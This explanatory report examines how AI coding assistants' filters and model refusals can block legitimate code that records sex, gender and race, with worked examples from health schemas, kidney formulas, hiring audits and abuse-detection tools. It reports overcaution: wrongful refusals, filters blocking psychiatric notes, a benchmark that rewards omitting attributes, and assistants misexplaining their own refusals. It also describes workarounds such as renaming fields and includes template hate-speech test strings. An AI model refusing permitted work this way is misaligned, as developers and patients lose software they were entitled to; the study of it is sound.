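These results probably exaggerate the problem. Several of the models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The posts are also hard for people to judge. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which collected the annotations, found little agreement even among members of the same community. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Other annotators might have produced a different majority judgment, so a system can hardly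 be expected to match it.

A "gender" column is much easier to judge than a reclaimed slur because no annotator would need to know who wrote it or how they meant it. A system that fails on reclaimed slurs may well handle the column correctly. The findings on ordinary identity terms by Hartmann and colleagues and by Proebsting and colleagues are therefore more relevant to coding than the findings on slurs, although neither team tested code.

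### Refusals by coding models

Even without a separate filter, the language model can decline to help. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, partly by showing them examples of requests and suitable answers. If most of the examples that mention transgender people ask for something hateful, a model could learn to associate the word "transgender" with harmful requests, much as a classifier does. A refusal is harder to adjust than a classifier's block because it has no threshold that a customer can change.

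Wrongful refusals now seem to be very rare in ordinary coding. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models programming tasks that can't be done, such as using a software package that doesn't exist. They added 91 similar tasks that can be done, to check that the models weren't refusing everything. Only one of the 1,547 responses to these solvable tasks was a wrongful refusal. The models more often failed to refuse when they should have, writing made-up code for 54 percent of the impossible requests.

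These tasks concerned packages, algorithms and distributed systems, and didn't target identity terms. The models were also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so the result provides little evidence about the filters that a company such as GitHub puts around a model. The study also found that one model, MiniMax-M3, gave no answer to 28 of 361 prompts because it spent its entire output allowance on reasoning.

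Refusals are far more common when a harmless request looks suspicious. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports results for Anthropic's Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The provider's classifier blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts, and the model refused another 6.2 percent in writing. When the classifier blocks a request, the developer may therefore mistakenly blame the model.

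A database table with a "gender" column surely looks more like an ordinary coding task than a trick question, but a table of slurs for a content moderation tool might not. The wrongful-block rate for either could fall anywhere between these results, and measuring it would require a test that combines code with identity terms.

Several recent studies examine closely related questions. In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) analysed 30.73 million Python programs from seven open-weight models. They told each model to take on a persona defined by a gender, a country or an occupation, then gave it a standard programming task unrelated to the persona. Occupations slightly changed how the models wrote the code, but no group's code was consistently less likely to work.

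This is mildly reassuring. If models had often refused prompts that named particular genders or countries, and those refusals counted as failures, the share of working programs should have varied noticeably between personas. After correcting for chance, it typically varied by at most about 0.3 percentage points. But the researchers didn't count refusals, and identity terms in a persona may have a different effect from identity terms in the code itself.

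*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) also put demographic details in coding prompts, this time for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The models sometimes mentioned gender when it was irrelevant to the task, and they referred to nationality in explanations, comments and occasionally the code. A model could therefore add an identity term to a program that doesn't need one, and an output filter could then block the suggestion because of that term, even if the developer had typed nothing about gender or nationality.

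The closest test is Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FairCoder*. They asked 11 models to write functions that score job applicants, college applicants or patients, and included attributes such as gender and race in the description of each person. They also asked for test cases for functions that judge personal traits. This is real code with identity terms in it, and the paper even reports a "refusal rate":

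*R* = responses without sensitive attributes / all responses

The formula counts an answer as a refusal whenever it leaves out the attributes. A complete, working function that scores job applicants by experience and ignores gender counts the same as "Sorry, I can't help with that." The rate therefore doesn't measure how often the models declined to write code.

FairCoder also rewards refusals. Its overall score combines *R* with a measure *E* of how evenly the model treats different groups when it does use the attributes:

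FairScore = *R* + *E* − *R* × *E*

If a model never uses the attributes, *R* is 1 and the FairScore is 1, the highest possible, whatever the value of *E*. This makes sense for a hiring function, which shouldn't consider gender, but a pay-gap report that ignored gender would be useless. A company that trained its models to do well on FairCoder alone could end up with an assistant that avoids protected attributes even in software that needs them.

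There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that isolates wrongful refusals or filter blocks caused by identity terms in code. Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could run the substitution test on a few hundred legitimate programs and count how often the assistant stops helping. They would have to test the finished product, because testing the model alone would miss any blocks by the filters around it.

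### Refusals without a reason

When a classifier blocks an answer or a model refuses to give one, the developer often can't find out why. In the 2024 Visual Studio case, Copilot withheld its answer to a question about software tests and cited "Responsible AI policies". The developer replied that they didn't know why the question would break any policy, and suggested that Microsoft at least link to an explanation. The complaint was still "under investigation" when Visual Studio Magazine reported on it.

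The magazine's writer asked Copilot how it decides what to refuse. Copilot listed six general principles, including transparency, and said it would answer potentially harmful prompts with "Sorry, I can't assist with that." This was the only explanation available, but a language model's description of its own rules isn't good evidence of how the filters around it work.

The message may also have given the wrong reason. If the real cause was a match with public code, the developer had no reason to wonder what was offensive about the question.

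Azure OpenAI gives more information when it blocks a prompt, because the error includes the category that triggered the filter. Pierre-Yves learned from it that Azure had classified a question about French grammar as sexual, and could tell at once that this was a mistake. But the error goes to the application that sent the prompt, and the application's developer decides what users see. The sample program in a Microsoft guide prints the error, which begins with a general statement that the prompt triggered the "content management policy". A coding assistant could show the category instead, or nothing.

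The model's own explanation isn't always reliable. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 programming conversations in which users seemed to misunderstand what the assistant could do. In 138 of them, the assistant said at least once that it was unable to do something, such as open a web page, and the reasons it gave were not always correct. A developer who asks why Copilot skipped the "gender" column could therefore receive a confident answer unrelated to the actual cause.

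## Software that must record sex, gender, race and ethnicity

Some programs can't work without identity terms. A hospital needs a patient's sex to interpret certain blood tests, and a health department needs racial data to find out whether one group is dying of a disease at a higher rate than another. These programs often need several fields where a customer table would have a single "gender" column, so an identity-term filter could interrupt a developer many times in one file.

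### Why one "gender" field often fails

HL7, an international organization, writes standards for exchanging health data. Its FHIR standard divides medical records into units such as Patient and Observation, so that a hospital and a laboratory with different software can read each other's data. The Patient unit has a field called "gender", which HL7 describes as "semantically vague". Some systems use it to choose the normal range for a blood test, and others to match a patient with an insurance claim.

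Problems arise when the sender and the recipient use the field differently. A receptionist might enter "male" so that staff address a patient correctly, and a laboratory might then compare the patient's hormone levels with typical levels for men. An early version of FHIR suggested that clinical decision software should use observations about the patient, when available, instead of this field.

HL7's Gender Harmony model separates the different meanings of sex and gender. Its five elements are gender identity, a "sex parameter for clinical use", recorded sex or gender, the name to use and pronouns. Sex recorded at birth and legal sex are both types of recorded sex or gender.

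A transgender man early in his transition, similar to one of HL7's examples, might have changed the sex on his passport and need a scan from a machine that accepts only M or F. His record would contain four different pieces of information.

| Information | This patient | FHIR element |
|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded at birth | Female | `individual-recordedSexOrGender`, with the type "sex assigned at birth" |
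| Legal sex | Male | `Patient.gender`, or a separate element if the system uses that field for something else |
| Gender identity | Man | `individual-genderIdentity` |
| Sex value for the scan | Female-typical | `patient-sexParameterForClinicalUse` |

If the hospital had only one field, "male" would be wrong for two of these rows and "female" for the other two.

The elements also have different sources. Gender identity comes only from the patient. It can change over time and can have more than one value, so the model stores dates with each answer. The clinical value comes from evidence such as hormone tests, genetic tests or a list of the patient's organs, and it can differ between tests of the same person. A doctor can use it to tell a laboratory that a patient has polycystic ovary syndrome, so that the laboratory doesn't reject her unusual hormone levels as a mistake.

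Recorded sex or gender is a value copied from a document or older system. The model stores the issuer's name with it because an "X" on a driving licence may mean different things in different places.

Sex recorded at birth may be unsuitable for medical calculations because, as HL7 warns, it may not reflect an adult's body. The value in a hospital's system may also differ from the birth certificate, because staff collect it in different ways. The US government office for health technology renamed its standard field from "Sex (Assigned at Birth)" to "Sex" after recognizing that people were also using it for the sex on official forms and the sex relevant to laboratory tests.

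ISO/IEC 5218, an international standard for recording sex, is much simpler. It has four codes:

- 0: not known
- 1: male
- 2: female
- 9: not applicable

These codes are short and work in any language, and a word list is unlikely to block a "1". They are good enough for copying M or F from a document. But a "1" alone could refer to the patient's legal sex, his gender identity or the right range for his blood test. A developer could use a separate field for each, but there would still be no code for a nonbinary person.

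HL7 added an "X" for nonbinary people to an older standard because some US states required it in reports. According to HL7, this was a stopgap, and the meeting that approved it also started the Gender Harmony Project.

Many programs don't need the full model. An appointment reminder needs a name and a telephone number, not the patient's sex at birth. Even in medicine, it is sometimes better to ask a more specific question, such as whether the patient has a prostate. But patients may be unconscious or may not want to list their organs, and another hospital's records may not include them. HL7 therefore keeps the clinical sex value as a substitute when these details are unknown.

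### Race and ethnicity in the US standard

For race and ethnicity, US federal agencies share a standard called Statistical Policy Directive 15. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House, revised it in 2024 for the first time since 1997. OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) sets seven minimum categories:

- White
- Black or African American
- Asian
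- Hispanic or Latino
- American Indian or Alaska Native
- Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander
- Middle Eastern or North African

OMB calls these categories socio-political and doesn't try to define race biologically. The directive doesn't require any agency to collect the data. Its purpose is to let people compare figures from the agencies that do.

The standard question is "What is your race and/or ethnicity? Select all that apply." A column that holds one value can't store an answer with several categories, so the developer needs a field that holds a list, or a second table with one row for each category a person chose.

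Agencies must also offer more detailed categories unless they get an exemption, and their software must be able to combine these into the seven broader ones. For example, "Israeli" and "Lebanese" both belong to "Middle Eastern or North African". Copilot's list of blocked words in 2021 included "Israel". A filter that searched for substrings would therefore block "Israeli", while one that matched only whole words would allow it.

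Health agencies want race data so they can compare death rates between groups. About 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 White Americans died of heart disease in 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). But the White population is much larger, and the death rate was 21 percent higher among Black Americans. To calculate these rates, a program needs a race field in both the death records and the population table.

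The 2024 standard remains in force, but its future is uncertain. In September 2025, OMB (2025) confirmed that the revisions "continue to be in effect" and gave agencies more time. That December, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that the Trump administration might not use them. Agencies now have until September 28, 2029 to change their forms, and OMB (2026) has postponed the deadline for their plans to March 2027.

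Some agencies have already changed their surveys, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Others still ask about Hispanic identity in a separate question and count people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. Software that combines data from several agencies may therefore need to support both formats. It can convert a new "Middle Eastern or North African" answer to the old "White" category, but it can't identify which old "White" answers came from people of Middle Eastern or North African origin.

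In September 2026 the administration went further and proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count should be "colorblind". The proposal was still open for comment at the start of November. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) points out that the proposal would not end federal race data, because the bureau could still ask about race in other surveys or take it from government records.

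Questions about gender identity have almost disappeared from planned federal data collection, according to the Federation of American Scientists. So some federal software may need fewer identity terms in future. A hospital's needs depend much less on the census, because doctors still have to know which range applies to a patient's blood test.

### A patient schema and a word list

The table below shows a small patient schema based on these standards. Bold type marks each match found by a filter with an invented word list: "sex", "gender", "race", "ethnicity", "man", "woman", "nonbinary" and "black". The filter ignores capitalization, splits names at underscores and compares whole words.

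| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| `patient_id` | A number |
| `name_to_use` | Text |
| `pronouns` | Text |
| `date_of_birth` | A date |
| `recorded_`**`sex`** | F, M, X or other text from the document |
| `recorded_`**`sex`**`_type` | "**sex** assigned at birth", "legal **sex**" |
| `recorded_`**`sex`**`_source` | "birth certificate", "passport" |
| **`gender`**`_identity` | "**woman**", "**man**", "**nonbinary**", "unknown" or the patient's own term |
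| **`sex`**`_for_clinical_use` | "female-typical", "male-typical", "specified" |
| **`race`**`_`**`ethnicity`** | One or more of OMB's seven categories, including "**Black** or African American" |
| `creatinine_mg_dl` | A number |

Six of the eleven field names and six of the permitted values contain a listed word. A customer table with one "gender" column would have one matching field name.

Matches in the values could cause stranger problems than matches in the field names. Agencies usually list race categories alphabetically, so if Copilot were completing this list and the filter cut its suggestion at the first match, the developer would get only "American Indian or Alaska Native" and "Asian". They would surely notice that five of the seven categories were missing. But if Copilot were adding dozens of detailed categories one at a time and the filter blocked only one, the gap would be easier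 to miss, and some patients might not find their group on the form.

Developers don't get to choose some of these names. HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* gives the clinical sex value a fixed identifier that ends in `patient-sexParameterForClinicalUse`. Another hospital's software will look for that exact identifier, and a filter that splits names at hyphens and capital letters will find "sex" in it.

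### A kidney test that depends on sex

Doctors often check kidney function by measuring creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle and that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A formula turns the result into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), roughly how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. Men have more muscle on average and produce more creatinine, so the same blood level usually means weaker kidney function in a woman than in a man.

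The US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK) publishes the standard formula from 2021, known as CKD-EPI. A developer could write it in Python like this, where `**` means "to the power of":

```python
def egfr(creatinine, age, sex):
    k = {"female": 0.7, "male": 0.9}[sex]
    a = {"female": -0.241, "male": -0.302}[sex]
    m = {"female": 1.012, "male": 1.0}[sex]
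    ratio = creatinine / k
    return (142 * min(ratio, 1)**a * max(ratio, 1)**-1.2
            * 0.9938**age * m)
```

All the numbers come from NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*. Three depend on sex: the creatinine level `k` at which the formula changes shape, the power `a` that applies below that level, and a final multiplier `m`.

If a 50-year-old has a creatinine level of 1.0 milligrams per decilitre, the level is above `k` for both sexes, so `a` has no effect.

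| Factor | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 142 | 142 |
| Creatinine | (1.0 ÷ 0.9)**⁻¹·²** = 0.881 | (1.0 ÷ 0.7)**⁻¹·²** = 0.652 |
| Age, 0.9938 multiplied by itself 50 times | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Final multiplier | 1 | 1.012 |
| **eGFR** | **about 92** | **about 69** |

For any creatinine level above 0.9, a woman's result is about 25 percent lower than that of a man of the same age.

This difference can change a diagnosis. Guidelines treat an eGFR below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease. *Prevalence and associated risk factors of chronic kidney disease*, a study of clinics in Quito, Ecuador, used this cut-off to count cases. For 50-year-olds with a creatinine level of 1.2, the formula gives about 74 for a man and 55 for a woman. If a developer left out sex and averaged the two results, both patients would get about 64, and the program would miss the woman's possible kidney disease.

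The code above stops with an error if the sex is missing or isn't one of the two expected values. This is safer than silently treating the patient as a man. It also means someone has to decide what to enter for a patient whose body doesn't match either group. HL7 gives this calculation as an example of how a laboratory uses the clinical sex value to choose which version of a formula to apply.

*Cystatin C-Based Equation to Estimate GFR* (Pottel, Björk and colleagues, 2023) presents a formula that uses cystatin C, a protein in the blood, instead of creatinine, and needs neither sex nor race. But NIDDK notes that doctors don't routinely measure cystatin C, so a program that receives only creatinine results still needs the patient's sex.

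Earlier versions of the creatinine formula also included race. Inker and colleagues (2021) removed it because they considered race a social category and not a biological one. They fitted a new formula without race to data from 8,254 people in ten studies, about a third of whom were Black.

According to NIDDK, the new formula gives results that are, on average, about 4 percent too high for people who aren't Black and about 4 percent too low for Black people. Nobody could have measured those errors without knowing the participants' race. A hospital that removes race from the calculation may therefore still need it in its records to check whether the calculation works equally well for everyone.

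### Typing, renaming or simplifying

A developer whose assistant stops at the word "sex" can write the code by hand, rename the field or simplify the schema.

Writing the code by hand leaves the schema unchanged, so it doesn't affect readability or data exchange. It takes time, though not much for a function as short as `egfr`. Copying the race categories from OMB's website would take seconds.

The main risk is a mistake in the numbers. If the developer used 0.9 as `k` for both women and men, the 50-year-old woman's result would be about 93 instead of 69, and the program would still appear to work. An assistant could make the same mistake. Either way, the developer should test the function against known results, such as the 92 and 69 above.

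Renaming a field may not avoid the filter. A developer could call the clinical sex value `field_7` in the hospital's own database and translate it into the FHIR name before sending it to another hospital. Data exchange would work normally, but the translation code has to contain `patient-sexParameterForClinicalUse`, so the filter could block that file instead.

The database would also be harder to read. Someone who finds an "F" in `field_7` can't tell whether it is the patient's legal sex or the value to use for blood tests, and both may be in the same table. A comment explaining the field would contain the word "sex", which a filter on the prompt might also catch. A neutral name such as `reference_range_group` would be better because it describes the field's purpose.

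Replacing the values with numbers is riskier, because the same number can mean different things in different programs. Fujii's *CKDEpi2021.creat* documents an R function that calculates the same kidney formula, using 0 for women and 1 for men. ISO/IEC 5218 uses 0 for unknown sex, 1 for men and 2 for women. If a developer passed ISO codes to Fujii's function, men would get the right result, but patients of unknown sex would get a result for women. The documentation doesn't define 2, so women's results might be missing or wrong.

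Simplifying the schema does the most damage when the program needs the information that is removed. If the developer merges the sex and gender fields into one column with the values M and F, the schema is easier to read and contains fewer words that could make the assistant stop. But when another hospital sends four values for the transgender man in the earlier example, the program has to discard at least two of them, and it can't restore them when it sends his record on.

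If a program never uses a patient's gender identity, leaving it out of the schema protects the patient's privacy and saves them a question. The developer should base that decision on what the program does, but a filter can push them to leave the field out whether or not the program needs it.

For most developers, typing the field by hand is the best of these options. It leaves no record, so it is hard to find out how often people have chosen one of the others.

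### What happens when the fields are wrong

HL7's guidance describes several ways that poor sex and gender fields can harm patients. One is that a laboratory may use the reference range for the wrong group, as in the kidney example, and miss a disease or report one that isn't there.

Patients can also miss screening. A health service that knows almost nothing about people except their "gender" field might invite everyone recorded as female to cervical cancer screening. It would miss a transgender man who has a cervix but is recorded as male, and it would invite women who have no cervix. HL7 recommends using a general version of the clinical sex value for this kind of outreach when there is no better information. If a patient isn't typically male or female in every respect, the value should be "specified", which means staff should check the details or do something that is safe for both sexes.

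An insurer may have a different sex on file for a patient than the hospital does, and it needs to recognize the patient before it can pay. HL7's solution is to create two linked Patient records for the same person, one for treatment and one for billing. A developer who didn't know this might "correct" one record to match the other and cause the next claim to fail.

These explanations describe how errors happen, but HL7 doesn't estimate how many patients miss a screening or get the wrong range because of a bad field. No study appears to trace any such error to a coding assistant's filter. Hospitals had vague "gender" fields long before coding assistants existed, so most of these errors must have other causes. A filter could plausibly make a bad schema slightly more likely by making the detailed version slower to write, but this is an inference.

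### When filters block clinical notes

There is better evidence of filters interfering with finished health software. The software sends medical text to a language model, and a filter on the model's service blocks the text. The reports mostly concern self-harm, not identity terms.

Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, describes a program that writes up doctors' dictated notes. It worked well until his team extended it to psychologists and psychiatrists. Azure's filter then blocked phrases such as "no self-injury intentions" and "suicidal thoughts considered / denied". Psychiatrists have to record whether a patient is at risk. Müller had already adjusted the filters and asked Microsoft for an exception. He warned that his team would have to switch to another provider if nothing changed.

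A Microsoft support employee agreed that these were false positives. The employee explained that the system can't reliably distinguish a clinical assessment from a person's actual intent to self-harm, and that Microsoft doesn't let customers completely remove self-harm protection from its general service. Microsoft considers limited exceptions for clinics that strictly control who can use the system.

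In the meantime, the staff member suggested that clinicians review each transcript and send the model only the parts they had approved or redacted. This could let the program run, but redaction, like simplifying a schema, can remove information that matters. If a clinician removes "suicidal thoughts denied" to get a note past the filter, the model's summary won't mention that anyone asked about suicidal thoughts.

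A second developer reported a similar problem a month later. *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case* (Elhanafy, 2025) describes a program that listened to appointments and produced notes in a standard medical format. Elhanafy had set the self-harm filter to block as little as possible, but the program still sometimes stopped partway through when a patient said something the filter rated as severe. The only reply on the page came from an AI system.

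Two forum posts can't show how common this is. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which the researchers ran 258 counselling transcripts through OpenAI's moderation service, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3. Two of the researchers also labelled the transcripts by hand to compare the systems' decisions with human ones.

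OpenAI's service flagged 2 percent of the material and ShieldGemma 1 percent. Llama Guard flagged 28 percent, but about nine-tenths of its flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice. Therapists routinely give advice, so many of these flags were for ordinary therapy. Without that category, Llama Guard would have flagged only about 3 percent. Most of the difference seems to come from the filter's policy, more than from confusion about words.

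Kim and colleagues were more worried about what the systems missed. Recall, the share of harmful therapist responses that a system caught, was 9 percent for OpenAI's service, 3 percent for ShieldGemma and 34 percent for Llama Guard. They also reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of acceptable responses that a system correctly leaves alone:

balanced accuracy = (recall + share of acceptable responses passed) / 2

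The scores were between 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than the 0.5 that a system would get by guessing.

These figures also imply that OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the acceptable responses, ShieldGemma almost none and Llama Guard about a third. These estimates are rough because they don't quite fit the overall flag rates. But they suggest that wrongful flags on therapy conversations are rare in two of the three systems, and that a system can flag many harmless responses and still miss most of the harmful ones.

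The study doesn't contradict Müller's experience. He was using Azure's filter, which Kim and colleagues didn't test, and a psychiatrist's dictated notes may mention suicide much more often than these counselling sessions did. Neither case involves source code. But GitHub's filters also cover self-harm, and a developer building software for psychiatrists will probably want sample notes to test it with. Copilot could conceivably block a test file containing "no self-injury intentions" for the same reason that Azure blocked the real notes, but nobody seems to have reported this.

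## Software that detects or prevents discrimination

A program that checks for discrimination has to name the groups it compares. An employer can't check whether it hires women as often as men unless its software records which applicants are women. Software that detects abuse needs a list of slurs or a set of examples that contain them. An identity-term filter could therefore hinder people trying to prevent discrimination and abuse.

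### The four-fifths rule in code

Suppose 100 men and 50 women apply for a job, and the company selects 60 of the men and 21 of the women for interview. A developer could compare the two groups in Python like this:

```python
applicants = pd.read_csv("applicants.csv")

men = applicants[applicants["sex"] == "male"]
women = applicants[applicants["sex"] == "female"]

rate_men = men["selected"].mean()      # 60 / 100 = 0.60
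rate_women = women["selected"].mean()  # 21 / 50  = 0.42
ratio = rate_women / rate_men          # 0.70

if ratio < 0.8:
    print("Check for disparate impact")
```

The "selected" column contains 1 for people the company selected and 0 for everyone else, so its average is the share selected.

The 0.8 threshold comes from guidelines that the EEOC (1978), which enforces US employment discrimination law, adopted with other federal agencies. Under their four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact, meaning that a hiring process disproportionately excludes one group. Here the ratio is 0.70, and the company would have had to select 24 women to reach 0.80.

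The two lines that split the applicants need identity terms, because "sex", "male" and "female" have to match the data. Elsewhere the words are only labels, and the developer could write `rate_a` and `rate_b`. A shorter version needs just one identity term:

```python
rates = applicants.groupby("sex")["selected"].mean()
ratio = rates.min() / rates.max()
```

The developer could move "sex" into a settings file, but the word would still have to appear there. Fairness libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for such checks, don't remove the need for it either. Fairlearn, a library that began at Microsoft, has a function called `demographic_parity_ratio` that returns the same 0.70. The function's name contains no identity term, but the developer still has to pass it the "sex" column.

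If someone deletes that column, the program can show only that the company selected 81 of 150 people. Very different outcomes would produce the same total.

| Men selected, of 100 | Women selected, of 50 | Total | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 21 | 81 | 0.70 |
| 54 | 27 | 81 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 41 | 81 | 0.49 |

In the last row the men do badly, and the program would miss that too. Missing data can also count against the employer, because under the EEOC guidelines agencies may infer disparate impact if an employer hasn't kept the required records and employs fewer people from a group than the labor market would suggest.

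The ratio can mislead when the numbers are small. If a company selects 6 of 10 men and 2 of 5 women, the ratio is 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. Even in the larger example, chance alone would produce a gap this big about 4 to 6 percent of the time, depending on the statistical test. A big employer can pass even when chance is unlikely to explain the difference. For example, selecting 6,000 of 10,000 men and 2,600 of 5,000 women gives a passing ratio of 0.87. The guidelines allow for both situations, so a serious audit needs a significance test as well as the ratio. Someone also needs to look for the cause, because a low ratio doesn't prove that anyone discriminated.

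### Should software be blind to protected attributes?

Leaving protected attributes out of software is appealing because a hiring program without a "sex" column can't directly deduct points from women, and nobody can misuse information the company never collected.

The usual reply is that other fields can stand in for the missing one. Suppose the company's program ignores sex but rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year, then selects 75 percent of the rest. Suppose also that more of the women than of the men have taken time out to look after children.

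| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 50 |
| No career gap | 80 | 28 |
| Selected | 60 | 21 |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The program treats a man and a woman with the same career identically, but the ratio is still 0.70. To find out that the rule about career gaps is responsible, the company has to compare the gaps of men and women, which requires the sex column it was supposed to do without. It can then ask whether an unbroken career matters for the job.

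Long before hiring software, the US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement mentioned race, but both disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The court ruled that such requirements could be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

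The US Justice Department now wants to limit that principle. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department gave a promotion exam, saw that white firefighters had done better and threw out the results. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that throwing them out was unlawful discrimination. So knowing the results for each group can lead an employer to treat people unfairly.

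But the same opinion gives a reason to keep auditing. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one kind of evidence that an employer discriminated on purpose. It also objects to the cost and the attention to race involved in studying whether a practice has a disparate impact, but concedes that employers often can't know without such a study. Even if the law punished only intentional discrimination, investigators would still need code that compares groups.

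It makes more sense to hide sex and race from the program that selects applicants than from the one that checks the selections. A company can keep this data in a separate table that recruiters can't see and combine it with the decisions only for the audit. This makes misuse harder, though still possible. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should already have safeguards against improper use of these records.

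### What the law requires in late 2026

US federal agencies are withdrawing much of the official support for such audits. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the part of its guidelines that explains how to justify a hiring test, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records by race, sex and ethnicity. OPM, the federal personnel agency, has already removed references to the guidelines from its rules.

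On December 8, 2026, the EEOC also voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, 2026). The requirement had covered private companies with at least 100 employees (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026).

None of this changes Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination at work. Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991, and workers can still sue. The National Law Review therefore suggests that employers keep collecting and analyzing the data, preferably through their lawyers. The four-fifths rule may lose its official status, but companies will still be able to use the calculation to find problems before they reach court.

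New York City's Local Law 144 goes further and requires audits. Employers that use automated tools to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion must have the tools audited for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity, and publish the results. The city's rules use almost the same ratio as the example above, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. They also require results for combined groups, such as Black women. Code to calculate these would include something like `groupby(["sex", "ethnicity"])`, which contains two identity terms.

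The city has enforced the law since July 2023, but in December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law was still in effect in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

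Employers don't have to act on a bad result, as the law firm Ogletree points out. But ignoring one could be risky. New York State has amended its human rights law to prohibit neutral practices that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, according to Paul Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update* (2026). A plaintiff could use a published ratio of 0.70 as initial evidence of such an effect.

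European Union data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive information, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but a company might need that information to find out whether its AI system discriminates. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, examines Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, which addressed this conflict by permitting some uses of the data.

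Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 widened the permission, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, and it now appears in a new article. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, companies that develop high-risk systems, including most hiring software, may "exceptionally" use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The use must be strictly necessary and meet several other conditions, including that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.

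The Act permits this but doesn't require anyone to collect sensitive data. Another part of the Act requires checking high-risk systems for bias, and the deadlines for those systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Sex isn't on the EU's list of especially sensitive data, so the audit of men and women above wouldn't need this permission, though ordinary privacy rules would still apply.

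The condition about synthetic data limits whose information a company can use, but it doesn't reduce the number of identity terms in the code. A developer who tests a system on 1,000 invented people still has to give each one an ethnicity. None of these laws requires a coding assistant to help, and the developer still has to deliver the audit if Copilot won't complete `groupby("ethnicity")`.

### Slur lists and test data

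Software that detects abuse is harder for a filter to handle because some of the words in it really are offensive. The clearest report is from the Lemmy user who had to remove the list of slurs from a detection script before Copilot would help. Another user replied that they would expect Copilot to censor slurs.

That expectation is reasonable for most files, and a filter that reacts to a long list of slurs is at least reacting to offensive words. The block was still wrong because the script was meant to find abuse. The report is more specific than most, but it is one person's account and omits the list, the Copilot version and the number of attempts.

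The developer could keep the slurs in a separate file and load them when the program runs:

```python
slurs = set(open("terms.txt").read().split())
matches = [word for word in message.split() if word in slurs]
```

If a program loads its word list from a separate file, the code itself contains no offensive terms. This is good practice anyway, because moderators can update the list without changing the program. Copilot's filter may still block the work, since Copilot can include text from related files in its prompt. Storing the words as hashes, as GitHub did in 2021, would hide them, but moderators couldn't read the list to check for outdated entries.

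A tool may need ordinary identity terms as well as slurs. Savarimuthu, Zareen and colleagues (2023), in *Barriers for Social Inclusion in Online Software Engineering Communities*, searched about three million comments from 189 software projects on Gitter, a chat service. They first used lists of offensive words to find 4,342 sentences, which people read to check whether they were offensive. The researchers then used nine more lists, one for each kind of personal attribute, such as gender, religion or disability, to work out whom the comments targeted. A filter that blocked either set of words would have interfered with the study.

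After further checks by hand, 605 comments remained. Of these, 474 contained insults about software, 40 concerned disability and 25 concerned sexual orientation. The human checks were essential, and even the final examples are debatable. Savarimuthu and colleagues list under age a comment from somebody complaining about feeling old.

Testing a moderation tool takes more offensive material than building a simple one. HateCheck, a test set that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, contains 3,728 short test cases, each labeled hateful or not. They cover 29 kinds of expression, including threats, slurs, deliberate misspellings and harmless sentences that resemble hate. Many come from templates with a gap for the name of a group. A developer could write a small test of the same type like this:

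```python
groups = ["women", "Muslims", "immigrants", "disabled people"]

for group in groups:
    check(f"I hate {group}.", hateful=True)
    check(f"Saying 'I hate {group}' is unacceptable.", hateful=False)
```

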